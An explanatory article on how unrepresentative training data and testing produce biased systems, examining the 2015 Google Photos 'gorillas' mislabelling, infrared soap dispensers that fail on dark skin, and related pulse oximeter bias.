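# Unrepresentative training data and biased image classifiers: the soap dispenser and Google Photos cases

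## What makes training data unrepresentative?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one of a set of labels, such as "dog" or "flower". It learns from pictures that people have already labelled. If some people rarely appear in those pictures, or appear only in certain ways, the classifier tends to make more errors on those people once it is in use.

Two episodes made the problem familiar to the public. In June 2015 Google's new Photos app labelled two Black people "gorillas", and the company apologised, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. In August 2017 a video spread online of a touchless soap dispenser that did not respond to a Black man's hand but released soap when he covered his palm with a white paper towel. Face2Face Africa reported that the video had more than two million views. Only the photo service was a trained classifier.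 The dispenser used infrared light, according to IBTimes UK's *'Racist' soap dispenser called out by Facebook employee*, and as far as anyone has reported, it had learned nothing from data. Unrepresentative training data therefore cannot explain the dispenser's failure, though testing it on an unrepresentative set of hands might.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier learns from a training set of labelled examples. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes the training set Google used when it added automatic search to its photo service in 2013. The team picked about 2,000 classes from the popular labels on Google+ Photos and used 5,000 training pictures from the web for each. Nobody has shown that this model made the Google Photos error two years later, but the paper does show how Google built such a system.

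The pictures are used to train a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network turns the pixel values of a picture into a score for each label. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 review, *Deep Learning*, explains that a network is "deep" when the arithmetic runs through many layers, each working on the output of the one before. In a typical image network, the first layer responds to edges at particular angles, the second to small arrangements of edges, and later layers to parts of objects and then whole objects. The network learns these features from the data rather than having engineers specify them, which LeCun and colleagues call the key aspect of deep learning. The data is therefore the network's only source of information about what a face or a hand looks like.

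Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. That number is the loss. For a single picture the usual choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If *p* is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1; if *p* is 0.1 it is about 2.3, so a confident mistake costs a lot. For a training set of *n* pictures, training tries to make small the average

L = (1/n) × (loss on picture 1 + loss on picture 2 + … + loss on picture n).

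Backpropagation computes, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss L. The software then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. L is an average over only the pictures in the training set, so people who will use the product but do not appear in the set have no influence on it.

Before training begins, developers hold back some labelled pictures as a test set. They run the trained network on these to estimate how well it will label new pictures. On Google's test set, the new network had twice the average precision of the other methods the team had tried. The team then cut the 2,000 classes to the 1,100 that the network labelled most precisely, and launched the product a little over six months after the research result that had inspired it.

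### Misses, false alarms and groups

Someone has to choose a threshold, the value that a classifier's score must pass before the system acts. Suppose a camera fires when its subject smiles, the classifier gives each face a score between 0 and 1, and the designer sets the threshold at 0.5. A smiling face that scores 0.4 produces a miss, a failure to detect something that is there. A frowning face that scores 0.6 produces a false alarm, a detection of something that is not there. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would make the camera fire at the smiling face, but also at more frowning faces. The designer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, without retraining the classifier.

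The terms "miss" and "false alarm" also apply to devices without a classifier, such as an infrared soap dispenser. The dispenser shines invisible light, and a hand reflects some of it back to a sensor. In Mic's *The Reason This "Racist Soap Dispenser" Doesn't Work on Black Skin*, an article about a similar case in 2015, Richard Whitney of the company Particle explained that the sensor never triggers if the hand reflects too little light. That failure is a miss, while Google's error was a false alarm for the label "gorilla".

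Both kinds of error can be more common in some groups than in others. To see this, a tester has to count errors separately for each group, which can be any set of people or images. Suppose a smile detector misses 5 of 100 smiling men and 20 of 100 smiling women. Its overall miss rate is 12.5%, but the rate is 5% for men and 20% for women.

Testers often group people by skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale, which the American dermatologist Thomas B. Fitzpatrick developed in 1975 to estimate how skin responds to ultraviolet light. Its six types range from type I, very pale skin that always burns and never tans, to type VI, the darkest skin, which never burns. The scale has known flaws as a measure of skin colour because it was designed for medical use.

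### Two meanings of "representative"

Training data is unrepresentative when its mix of people or conditions differs from the mix where the system is used. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes this as a gap between the development population, on which engineers build and test the model, and the use population, to which the model is applied after release. The two populations can differ in place or time. For example, data that represents Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and data from Boston thirty years ago may not represent Boston today.

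Statisticians have never agreed on what a representative sample is. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) revisits a 1979 survey that found six different uses of the phrase. Two of them matter most for classifiers. A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group present in its true proportion, or it can provide coverage, with every relevant group present in any proportion.

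A dataset can match a population's proportions without covering its variation well. If 5% of a product's users belong to some group, a proportional dataset of 10,000 pictures has 500 pictures of them. When those 500 are divided by age, pose and lighting, many combinations will have only a few examples or none. Suresh and Guttag also use the example of a 5% group, and argue that even perfect sampling from the true population will probably leave the model less reliable for that group. Coverage is the more useful standard if the aim is a low error rate for everyone, but it has a practical limit. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the people in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, which could balance only one attribute at a time. Balancing race and gender together left too few pictures in the smaller categories.

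### Too few pictures, narrow pictures, bad labels

A training set can be unrepresentative in the images it contains or in the labels people have given them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) write the distribution of images as P(X) and the distribution of labels given an image as P(Y|X). Most discussion of biased data concerns P(X), which can be unrepresentative in two ways, only one of which can be found by counting the people from each group.

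Training data can be unrepresentative because it has too few examples of one group, which a count of the examples can reveal. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector then misses women's smiles less often. This is the simplest version of the problem and the one most people have in mind.

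A group can also appear in large numbers but only in a narrow range of conditions. *REVISE* (2020) presents a tool for finding such patterns and applies it to COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs that already had Fitzpatrick skin-type labels for the people in it. The darker a person's skin, the smaller and further from the centre they tended to be in the picture. People with darker skin also appeared more often in outdoor transport scenes, near buses and motorcycles, and less often in homes, near beds and couches. A network trained on COCO would therefore have relatively few large, central, indoor views of dark-skinned people to learn from, however many such people the collection contained. Counts can also miss differences in what people are doing. In OpenImages, another large collection, men and women appeared with organs (the musical instrument) at rates that did not differ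 significantly, but the men were likely to be playing the organ, while the women were often just standing near it.

Training images taken under narrow conditions do not always harm a classifier. Google's 2013 training images came from the web, where a photo of a flower is usually a composed close-up of one bloom, while its users' own photos were cluttered and unplanned. Rosenberg acknowledged the mismatch but reported that the network still performed well. Such a mismatch is a reason to test a classifier, but it does not by itself prove that the classifier fails.

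Labels can also be biased. Chen and Joo tested whether annotators call men and women "happy" equally often when they make the same facial movements. They used software to detect two movements, raised cheeks and pulled-up lip corners, after checking that it was about equally accurate for both sexes. In ExpW, a set of 91,793 faces from the web, annotators had labelled 87% of the women who showed both movements "happy", but only 80% of the men. Two smaller sets of photographs taken in laboratories showed no significant gap. Chen and Joo suspect that experts had vetted the laboratory labels, whereas untrained people had labelled the faces from the web.

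A classifier trained on the web faces reproduced the difference in how men and women were labelled. On test pictures in which 36.3% of each sex were truly happy, it classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. When Chen and Joo altered the training labels to remove the gap, the figures became 36.6% and 36.0%. The second run also used a more evenly balanced set of pictures, so the new labels may not account for all of the improvement. Chen and Joo found no systematic difference in labelling between racial groups, but they caution that white people dominated most of the datasets and that a more balanced set is needed to settle the question.

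Some labels are also loaded, meaning they are accurate for most pictures but insulting when misapplied. Labeling a Black person "gorilla" repeats an old racist slur. This makes the error far worse than mistaking a donkey for a dog, which Rosenberg listed in 2013 as a reasonable error.

The right remedy depends on which fault the data has. Suresh and Guttag describe a colleague of their imaginary engineer whose program rates job candidates and scores women too low. He copies her remedy and collects many more examples of women, but the program does not improve. His labels were ratings given by people, and the ratings in the new examples were biased in the same way.

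### Why the usual test does not reveal the gap

Developers commonly create a test set by splitting one collection of pictures in two. If the split is random, a group that is scarce in the training set will be about as scarce in the test set. If the collection shows that group only outdoors, the test can't reveal errors on indoor pictures. Bad labels are worse, because a classifier that has learned the annotators' mistake is marked correct for repeating it. The score is a good estimate of how the classifier will do on more pictures from the same source, but the images it encounters in use come from a different source.

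Using a test set from elsewhere helps only if that set is more representative. Suresh and Guttag note that dark-skinned women made up just 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two standard collections for testing face analysis. A program that misclassified all of those images and no others would still have scored 92.6% on Adience and 95.6% on IJB-A.

Image collections differ measurably from one another, even when they are meant to depict the same visual world. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros took two classes that several popular collections shared, "car" and "person", and trained detectors on one collection and tested them on the others. Performance dropped sharply on the other collections, as *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) recounts. Large modern collections still differ. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that a network trained to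 identify which of three such collections a picture came from was right for 84.7% of held-out pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. If all three had been fair samples of the same world, the network could not have done better than guessing. The result does not show which features distinguish the collections, so it does not prove that any group of people is missing from them.

Google's 2013 test was better in one way than simply splitting one dataset into training and test sets, because its test pictures looked quite different from the web pictures used for training. But Rosenberg gave no error rates for separate groups of people, so a good average could hide a bad result for one group. Measuring a dataset's bias properly would also require comparing it with the real visual world, and *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) points out that this world would have to be represented by another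 dataset, which could be biased too.

### Skew without prejudice

In statistics, bias means error that leans in one direction, rather than the prejudice the word suggests in ordinary speech. Random error, by contrast, balances out on average. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) distinguish statistical bias, which comes from unrepresentative samples, from the human bias of individuals and groups and the systemic bias of institutions. They write that statistical bias can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. For example, a team that gathers pictures through a smartphone app will end up with too few older and poorer people because fewer of them own smartphones.

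The categories overlap in practice. The "happy" labels in ExpW probably reflect a stereotype that the annotators held, most likely without being aware of it, and the classifier trained on those labels turned it into a statistical error. A skewed training set is therefore not evidence that its makers were prejudiced, and makers with good intentions can still produce one. Adding more pictures and labels will not average out the skew if they are collected in the same way as the old ones.

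## Why did the soap dispenser ignore a dark-skinned man's hand?

The most likely reason is that his hand reflected too little infrared light to trigger the dispenser's sensor. But nobody has reported measuring that light, and dark and pale skin look much more alike in infrared than in visible light. The explanation also fits the later of the two famous videos of such failures better than the earlier one.

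### Two videos

In 2015, a soap dispenser in a Marriott hotel washroom in Atlanta failed to respond to the hands of T.J. Fitzpatrick, who was attending the science fiction convention Dragon Con. (The Fitzpatrick skin scale is not named after him.) His friend Larry, who is white, tried next and got soap. Fitzpatrick told Mic that he had tried every dispenser in the room, perhaps ten, and none had worked. On every visit he had to ask his friend to get soap. The dispensers came from a British company, Technical Concepts. Neither the company nor the hotel answered Mic's requests for comment.

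Chukwuemeka Afigbo, Facebook's head of platform partnerships in the Middle East and Africa, posted the second video, from August 2017. A white man puts his hand under a dispenser and gets soap on the first try. A dark-skinned man then waves his hand under it in various directions for more than ten seconds but gets no soap until he covers his palm with a paper towel. According to the NZ Herald, the dispenser appeared to be a model from Shenzhen Yuekun Technology, a Chinese manufacturer, and cost as little as $15 in bulk.

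The paper towel makes the second video much better evidence than the first. The man and the dispenser stayed the same, so a broken dispenser cannot explain the failure. The result also fits an active sensor better than a passive infrared one. A passive infrared sensor responds to body heat, and a towel would block some of it. An active sensor shines its own light and measures how much comes back, and a white towel reflects light well. But a towel is also flatter than a palm and may have been closer to the sensor, so the clip cannot show that skin colour alone made the difference.

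### From a flash of light to a drop of soap

Neither manufacturer is known to have published its circuit, but the general design is common. Silicon Labs' *Si1102 and Si1120 Designer's Guide* (2015) describes two chips that work this way, and mentions hand washers and paper towel dispensers as uses for the simpler one, the Si1102. A dispenser built around such a chip would work as follows:

1. An infrared LED, a small lamp whose light people cannot see, gives a very short flash.
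2. The hand reflects part of the flash, and some of the reflected light reaches a detector near the LED. The detector turns the light into an electric current.
3. The chip cancels out the current that the room's own light produces, which leaves only the signal from the flash.
4. The chip compares this signal with a fixed threshold, which the designer sets by choosing a resistor.
5. If the signal passes the threshold, the chip switches its output and the dispenser runs its pump. If it does not, nothing happens until the next flash.

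The sensor therefore measures the strength of a reflection and has no other way of detecting a hand. A pale object far away and a dark object close by can produce the same signal. In the simplest case the signal is

S = k × R / d²

where R is the share of the light that the hand reflects, d is its distance from the sensor, and k is a constant that depends on the LED and the detector. The pump runs when S reaches the threshold.

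Suppose the sensor detects one person's hand at up to 10 cm, and a second person's hand reflects half as much light. The second hand produces the same signal only when the square of its distance is half as large, at 10 × √½, or about 7 cm. If both people hold their hands 8 cm away, only the first gets soap. The second can still get soap by moving a centimetre closer, if the dispenser leaves room, so a difference of this size would make the dispenser awkward to use but not useless.

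The d² in the formula is a simplification. Scheer, Rohde and colleagues (2024), in *Customizable Presentation Attack Detection for Improved Resilience of Biometric Applications*, use it for the infrared skin detector they built. For objects that do not fill the beam, Silicon Labs says the signal falls with the fourth power of distance, because an object farther away catches less of the outgoing light and less of the light it reflects gets back to the detector. Under that rule, the dispenser would detect the second hand at up to 8.4 cm, so both people would get soap at 8 cm.

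A designer can make up for a weak reflection with a brighter LED, a more sensitive detector or a lower threshold. Richard Whitney, the product executive who explained the sensor to Mic, said that the detector's gain, or sensitivity, would have to go up to allow for variations in skin colour. These changes also make false alarms more likely. If the designer halves the threshold in the example, the sensor detects the second hand at 10 cm again, but it now detects the first at 14 cm, and a pale sink 12 cm below the sensor might set off the pump. The designer of a smile-triggered camera faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

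More elaborate devices avoid this trade-off by adjusting their light to the user, which a sensor with one fixed threshold and one fixed brightness cannot do. Gizmodo's *Why Can't This Soap Dispenser Identify Dark Skin?* quotes an interview in which Bharat Vasan of Basis Science, a maker of wearable monitors, said that his company's product shines more brightly on darker skin.

### How much skin tones differ in infrared

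Skin gets much of its colour from melanin, a pigment in the epidermis, which is the thin outer layer of the skin. Melanin absorbs light, but it absorbs infrared much less than visible light. Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024), in *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, give a formula for the absorption of melanosomes, the tiny bodies in skin cells that hold the pigment:

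absorption per centimetre = 519 × (wavelength / 500 nm)^−3.53

For green light, at a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm), this is about 371. At 850 nm, the infrared wavelength at which Silicon Labs' chips perform best, it is about 80. At 940 nm, also infrared, it is about 56, or 15% of the figure for green light.

We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much light the skin reflects. Vasudevan and colleagues use 2% and 43% as low and high values for the share of the epidermis that melanosomes fill. If light crosses 0.1 mm of epidermis each way, and that layer is one-fifth water, the darker skin returns only about 9% as much green light as the paler skin, but about 59% as much light at 850 nm and 69% at 940 nm. In the dispenser example, this would shorten the range from 10 cm to about 7.7 cm at 850 nm or 8.3 cm at 940 nm. The calculation ignores scattering and compares two extremes,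 so it gives only the general size of the effect.

Measurements on real skin also show that skin types differ less in infrared than in visible light, though researchers describe the remaining gap differently. Scheer and colleagues' reflectance curves for the six Fitzpatrick skin types are far apart in visible light but come together above about 900 nm. Piazena, Meffert and Uebelhack (2017) found that the light returned from the skin of healthy volunteers with different skin types still depended significantly on melanin up to about 900 nm. *Is Facial Recognition Biased at Near-Infrared Spectrum As Well?* (2022) calls the variation between races "almost negligible" in near-infrared light, which seems too strong for the shorter infrared wavelengths.

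The effect of skin tone therefore depends heavily on the exact wavelength, which no report on either dispenser gives. At 940 nm, skin tone should make little difference. At 850 nm, it could matter for a hand near the limit of the sensor's range. Silicon Labs also says that visible red LEDs can be useful in short-range products such as hand washers. Those would work much less well with dark skin, because melanin absorbs red light at 660 nm about three and a half times as strongly as infrared at 940 nm, by the formula above.

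The obvious dataset to consult, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not quite settle the matter. Cooksey, Allen and Tsai (2017), in *Reference Data Set of Human Skin Reflectance*, provide measurements from 100 volunteers, from ultraviolet through visible light and far into the infrared, but they did not try to select people by skin tone or report results by it. The NIST measurements do show why infrared suits this job. *Gesture Recognition using Reflected Visible and Infrared Light Wave Signals* (2020) plots the average for 28 people from the NIST project and finds that skin reflects most between 600 and 1,200 nm, a range that includes both common infrared wavelengths.

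Cooksey and colleagues also measured the inner forearm, whereas a dispenser usually shines its light on the palm. NIST's *Reflectance Measurements of Human Skin* notes that reflectance varies significantly within one person as well as between people. In people with dark skin, the palms are usually paler than the rest of the arm, so forearm measurements would probably overstate the difference a soap dispenser encounters.

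### Was skin tone the cause in 2015?

Whitney doubted that skin color was the cause. He accepted that a dark enough surface, such as Vantablack, a coating that reflects just 0.035% of light, would never trigger the sensor. But no one's skin is anywhere near that dark, and the two men's palms looked very similar in the video. A sensor that could detect one palm and not the other would need such a narrow range of sensitivity that Whitney would expect it "to cause all sorts of other problems". He thought that the sensor might have responded only to hands at certain angles, or that Fitzpatrick might have held less of his hand under it. Whitney added that he has "pasty white skin" himself and still has to wave his hands around to trigger automatic faucets.

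There are good technical reasons for this doubt. A camera records visible light, in which skin tones differ most, so two palms that look similar on video should be even more similar in infrared. The fixed threshold may also drift with temperature, supply voltage and the age of the LED, by around 20% or more according to Silicon Labs. If one palm reflected only 10% less than the other, a drift that large could easily make the dispenser work for both men or for neither.

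On the other hand, Fitzpatrick said that about ten dispensers had failed for him, which a single badly adjusted sensor can't easily explain. If he was right, his hands consistently differed from Larry's in some way, perhaps in the reflectance of his palms or in the distance and angle at which he held them. Swapping the two men's hand positions, or giving Fitzpatrick a paper towel, would have helped to separate these explanations. The 2015 video therefore shows a real failure but doesn't establish its cause.

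### An experiment with paper hands

Very little research has tested whether skin tone affects these sensors. In *Sensitivity of Infrared Sensor Faucet on Different Skin Colours* (2022), Ren and Heacock reported an experiment at the British Columbia Institute of Technology and said they had found no earlier study of the question. Ren, a student, had cards printed in six colours to match the Fitzpatrick scale. She cut them into the shape of a hand and attached them to her own hand, covering it completely. She held 30 cards of each colour under an infrared faucet in a campus washroom, at the same position and angle each time, while a classmate timed how long the water took to start.

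The darkest cards started the water in only 5 of 30 trials. The faucet generally took longer to respond to darker cards, but the third, fourth and fifth colours did not differ significantly from one another, while the darkest differed from all the rest. A fixed threshold could produce this pattern if most colours reflected enough light to pass it and the darkest usually did not.

The main weakness is that the cards were ink on paper. The printer matched visible colours, but two surfaces that look equally brown can reflect very different amounts of infrared. Many black inks contain carbon, which absorbs infrared strongly, whereas melanin absorbs it weakly. The darkest card may therefore have reflected much less infrared than any human palm does.

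The order of the trials is another problem. Ren tested all the palest cards first and all the darkest last, so anything that changed during the session would have affected the darkest cards most. Patterson and Watson note in their patent for infrared faucets, *Method of automatic standardized calibration for infrared sensing device*, that water droplets near the detector can make the faucets malfunction and that the sensor's output falls as the battery runs down. Shuffling the cards would have spread either effect across all the shades.

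Ren and Heacock acknowledge the fixed order and that the classmate knew the study's purpose. These limitations could have shifted the timings by a fraction of a second, but they are unlikely to explain 25 trials in which the water did not start. They tested one faucet, and other models may be more or less sensitive. Their conclusion that the faucet is racially biased goes beyond the evidence. The experiment shows that an ordinary infrared faucet can fail on a dark surface at a distance where it detects paler ones, which makes the explanation for the videos plausible. The same test with real hands, in random order, would be much more convincing.

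Hansa, a faucet manufacturer, says that variations in skin colour can cause infrared sensors to react imprecisely and that dark surfaces can delay detection. It makes this claim while advertising a different type of sensor, so it has a reason to stress the weakness.

### A threshold tuned on too few hands

The set of hands on which engineers tune and test a dispenser may resemble unrepresentative training data, although neither dispenser is known to have contained a trained model. Suppose the engineers try a prototype on a dozen colleagues and, to avoid false alarms, choose the highest threshold that works for all of them at 8 cm. If the least reflective of those hands returns 50% of the light, a customer whose hand returns 40% will have to hold it within about 7.2 cm. Because the prototype passed every test, the engineers have no reason to suspect a problem that a person with dark skin might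 find within minutes.

Patterson and Watson's patent describes how a manufacturer might calibrate such a sensor. The faucet's electronics flash infrared light at a test object, adjust the brightness until the reflected signal is near the middle of a preset range, and store that setting. The test object is typically a white card "simulating the hands of a user", though the patent allows any other object. The purpose is to make every faucet behave alike, and a white card suits this purpose because it always reflects the same amount. However, it is a poor substitute for a dark hand if nobody also checks the result on real people.

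Nothing connects this patent to the dispensers in the videos, although the towel that worked in 2017 was much like a white card. Neither Technical Concepts nor Shenzhen Yuekun is known to have published how it set its thresholds or whose hands it tested on, so unrepresentative testing is only a reasonable guess for both products.

Some researchers believe that the industry knew about the problem long before the videos. *Does Technology Have Race?* (Hankerson et al., 2016) lists faucets among several technologies that work less well for people with dark skin. According to Ren and Heacock, the paper argues that people had recognised the problem since the 1990s and that manufacturers adjusted faucets for the Indian market to suit darker skin. If that is right, manufacturers knew how to fix the fault and did so where most of their customers had dark skin.

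Hankerson and colleagues also criticize the major brands for letting users adjust a faucet's range but not its sensitivity to darker skin. In a sensor with a single threshold, these are the same adjustment, because a setting that detects a pale hand from further away also detects a dark hand from further away. The difficulty is that someone has to know the setting exists and have a reason to change it, and a hotel guest who gets no soap can do neither.

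In his original post, Afigbo suggested that the product would have been better if its makers had included someone with dark skin, Gizmodo reports. That is plausible, because people tend to try a prototype on their own hands first. But nobody has reported who worked on the dispenser, and any team could have found the fault by testing it on a wider range of people. Designers can also avoid the problem by measuring something other than the strength of reflected light. Ren and Heacock suggest ultrasonic sensors, which use sound to detect an object within a certain distance.

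### Pulse oximeters

Researchers have studied the effects of skin colour far more thoroughly in pulse oximeters than in soap dispensers. A pulse oximeter is a medical device, usually clipped onto a finger, that shines red and infrared light into the finger to estimate the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs treatment, so an error can do much more harm than a soap dispenser that fails to work.

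Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2020. According to Vasudevan and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Black patients in studies from the COVID-19 pandemic were three times as likely as white patients to have a normal oximeter reading when their blood oxygen was low. In classifier terms, these errors are misses, and their consequences included delays in detecting COVID-19.

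Melanin reduces red light more than infrared. *Exploring the bias* uses a computer simulation of an oximeter to compare how much light reaches a depth of one millimetre in light and dark skin. The peak intensity in the dark skin was 38% of its value in the light skin for infrared, but only 5% for red. Oximeters rely on comparing the two colours, so this difference is an obvious possible cause of their bias. The difference may not fully explain the bias, because oximeters use the part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse, and a constant loss of light in the skin should largely cancel out. Vasudevan and colleagues write that the mechanism remains unclear.

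A longer wavelength does not necessarily solve the problem. *Melanin Bias in Cerebral fNIRS* simulates devices that measure the brain by sending infrared light through the head. Sensitivity with dark skin was 20% of its light-skin value at 850 nm and 30% at 940 nm. These losses are much larger than a soap dispenser's should be, because the light has to travel deep into the head and out again. At 940 nm, water also absorbed so much light that the device had very little signal for anyone.

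Oximeters are closer to trained classifiers than soap dispensers are. Manufacturers usually calibrate them by comparing their readings with blood samples from volunteers, so the choice of volunteers can affect the result. Checking for bias is hard because many studies have recorded patients' race instead of their skin colour. The Fitzpatrick scale is only a partial improvement. It was first designed for people with white skin, the two darkest types were added later, and type VI alone covers a wide range of melanin levels. Vasudevan and colleagues recommend more research on melanometers, which estimate the amount of melanin from reflected light.

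The FDA issued a safety warning about oximeters during the pandemic and held an expert meeting in 2022. In January 2025 it published draft guidance asking manufacturers to test new oximeters on more people with a wider range of skin tones.

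## What caused Google Photos to label two Black people "gorillas"?

Google has never published an explanation. Two former employees said years later that the training set had too few photos of Black people. Yonatan Zunger, the Google engineer who answered the original complaint, instead cited lighting and faces that the software had failed to find. He reportedly wrote in 2017 that the training data included people of all races. The two claims about the training data are compatible, because a training set can include every race and still have too few pictures of one. But without Google's data, nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor mattered.

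### From the first tweet to the apology

Google launched Photos as a separate app in May 2015. It recognised what was in users' pictures and sorted them into labelled folders. On the evening of 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, was scrolling through his pictures, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). The app had sorted his brother's graduation correctly. His screenshot also showed sensible folders for aeroplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. But the app had put pictures of Alciné and a friend at a concert, both of them Black, in a folder labelled "Gorillas".

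Alciné posted the screenshot on Twitter. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* (2015) reproduces further tweets in which he asked what sample images Google had collected to get such a result. He wrote that he understood how such errors happen and that the real problem was why. He took the error as a sign of whom Google saw as its target market. He said the app did this only with photos of him and that one friend.

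Zunger, chief architect of social, replied within an hour and a half, according to The New York Times (2015). He rejected the remark about the target market, called the error "100% Not OK" and asked for permission to examine Alciné's account. Hours later he wrote that the app should no longer make folders with that label. Searches for the word could still return photos in which the software had not detected a face, and his team was working on those. Mashable's *Google Photos identified two black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reported that the label was gone from Alciné's app within 15 hours.

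Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and was still working out exactly how the error had happened. According to the BBC, Zunger also announced longer-term fixes involving "words to be careful about in photos of people" and better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

Later accounts differ on what the folder contained. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) describes more than 80 photos that Alciné had taken of his friend nearly a year earlier, at a concert in Prospect Park. Alciné's tweets from the time mention photos of the two of them together, so the usual description of two mislabelled people is probably right. The number of photos is weak evidence of how often the app made this error. Pictures from one concert share the same faces, clothes and light, so whatever misled the classifier in one would probably mislead it in many others. Mashable knew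 of no other users who had complained of similar labels.

### Too few photos and too few testers

Alciné suspected the training data from the start. In a later interview with Metz, he compared it to the ingredients of a lasagne, which ruin the whole dish if the cook gets them wrong early on.

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology supported his suspicion in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). They said the software confused darker-skinned people with gorillas because Google had not put enough photos of Black people in its training data. This would explain why the error affected two Black people. A network trained on few dark-skinned faces may give the correct label a low score when such a face appears in an unusual pose or light, so a wrong label can score higher.

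The former employees are the only insiders known to have blamed a shortage of photos. But they spoke anonymously, eight years after the event, and gave no figures, so it is unclear how many photos "not enough" meant. In the same article, a Google spokesman said the company had since improved its technology by "diversifying our image datasets", among other things. That suggests the earlier datasets lacked variety, although a company would probably diversify its data after such a scandal whatever the cause.

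The former employees also said that Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before release. This would explain why Google missed the error, but not why the classifier made it. Alciné similarly told HuffPost that a diverse testing team could have caught the problem by trying the app on themselves (*Google Apologizes For Tagging Photos Of Black People As 'Gorillas'*, 2015). Black and Latino employees together made up 5% of Google's workforce at the time.

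Whether more testers would have helped depends on how common the error was, which nobody outside Google knows. Suppose 100 Black employees had tried the app on their own photos. If the error appeared in the photo library of one Black user in 50, the chance that at least one of them would have seen it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If it appeared for only one in 5,000, the chance falls to about 2%.

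Internal testing caught a similar error some years later. A person who worked at Google at the time told The New York Times that the company's Nest home-security camera, which used AI to judge whether a person on the property was familiar, had mistaken some Black people for animals. Google rushed to fix the fault before customers had access to the product. This account comes from one unnamed source, but it suggests that such errors can be common enough for a company to find them before release.

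### Lighting and missed faces

In his 2015 tweets, Zunger put more emphasis on how the software processed pictures, saying that different skin tones and lighting needed different handling of contrast. This could explain why the app mislabelled the concert photos and apparently no others of Alciné, since his skin was the same in every picture but the light at a concert is often poor. However, the former employees' account also fits this detail, because a network trained on few dark-skinned faces might label them correctly only in good light.

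Zunger's remark about missed faces is less clear, but it suggests that Google's first repair relied on a face detector, a program that finds faces in a picture. The app probably withheld the "gorilla" label whenever the detector found a face. A photo of a person would then get the label only if the classifier mistook the person for a gorilla and the detector missed the face. Suppose the classifier makes that mistake in one of every 10,000 photos of people, and the detector misses the face in one of every 20. If the errors were independent, one photo in 200,000 would get the label. The rate would probably be higher, because a dim photo makes both errors more likely.

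The missed faces explain why some photos were still mislabelled after the first fix, but they may not be why the classifier confused people with gorillas in the first place. Training data could also still be at fault, since face detectors usually learn from labelled pictures too, and a shortage of dark-skinned faces in the detector's training set could have made it miss them more often.

Zunger also tweeted that the app had until recently confused white faces with dogs and seals, according to Forbes' *Google Photos Tags Two African-Americans As Gorillas Through Facial Recognition Software* (2015). If so, the app mistook people for animals more widely than Alciné's photos suggested, and Google's engineers had seen a similar error before he complained. That makes the lack of testing on Black users harder to excuse.

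Zunger's tweet does not show that the app treated everyone equally, because he gave no examples or error rates. If the app had labelled one in 100,000 photos of white people as dogs or seals, and one in 10,000 photos of Black people as gorillas, his tweet would have been true, but photos of Black people would still have been mislabelled in this way ten times as often.

By 2017 Zunger had left Google. In an essay that year, *Asking the Right Questions About AI*, he reportedly wrote that the training data had included "a wide range of people of all races and colors". He reportedly contrasted this with HP's webcams, which had failed to follow a Black man's face and, by his account, had been trained only on white faces. He also reportedly wrote that common standards for a good photograph still favour white faces.

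Zunger had led Google's work on social products, including photos, so he was in a good position to know, but he also had a reason to defend that work. Even if his description is accurate, it does not contradict the former employees. For example, a collection of a million photos of people could cover a wide range of races but include only 20,000 photos of Black people, which an engineer could reasonably call too few. His comment about photographic standards also suggests how the data might have been unrepresentative. If photographers light and expose their pictures to suit pale skin, a training set may contain many pictures of Black people but few clear ones.

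### Other possible causes

Babak Hodjat, chief scientist of the AI start-up Sentient Technologies, suggested instead in the Wall Street Journal's *Google Mistakenly Tags Black People as 'Gorillas,' Showing Limits of Algorithms* (2015) that the system might not have seen enough pictures of gorillas to learn how they differ from people. This is possible in principle, because a classifier needs good examples of both categories to tell them apart. But Rosenberg reported that Google's 2013 photo search used 5,000 training pictures for each label. If the 2015 app followed the same practice, it probably had plenty of gorilla pictures.

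Hodjat also said that most such systems give their best guess at a label even when they are unsure. A higher confidence threshold for "gorilla" might therefore have kept the label off the concert photos. The system would have missed more real gorillas, but that would have bothered very few users. Google has not published the confidence scores or the threshold, so the label could have been a weak guess or a confident one.

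The training data may also have contained racist labels. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, an article about later errors, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, suggests that the people who tagged the training images might have used racist tropes on purpose. Google's 2013 system learned from web pictures, and racists post pictures of Black people with this slur attached. If a few such pictures were in the "gorilla" class, the classifier would have learned the insult directly. No one has reported any evidence that this happened in 2015.

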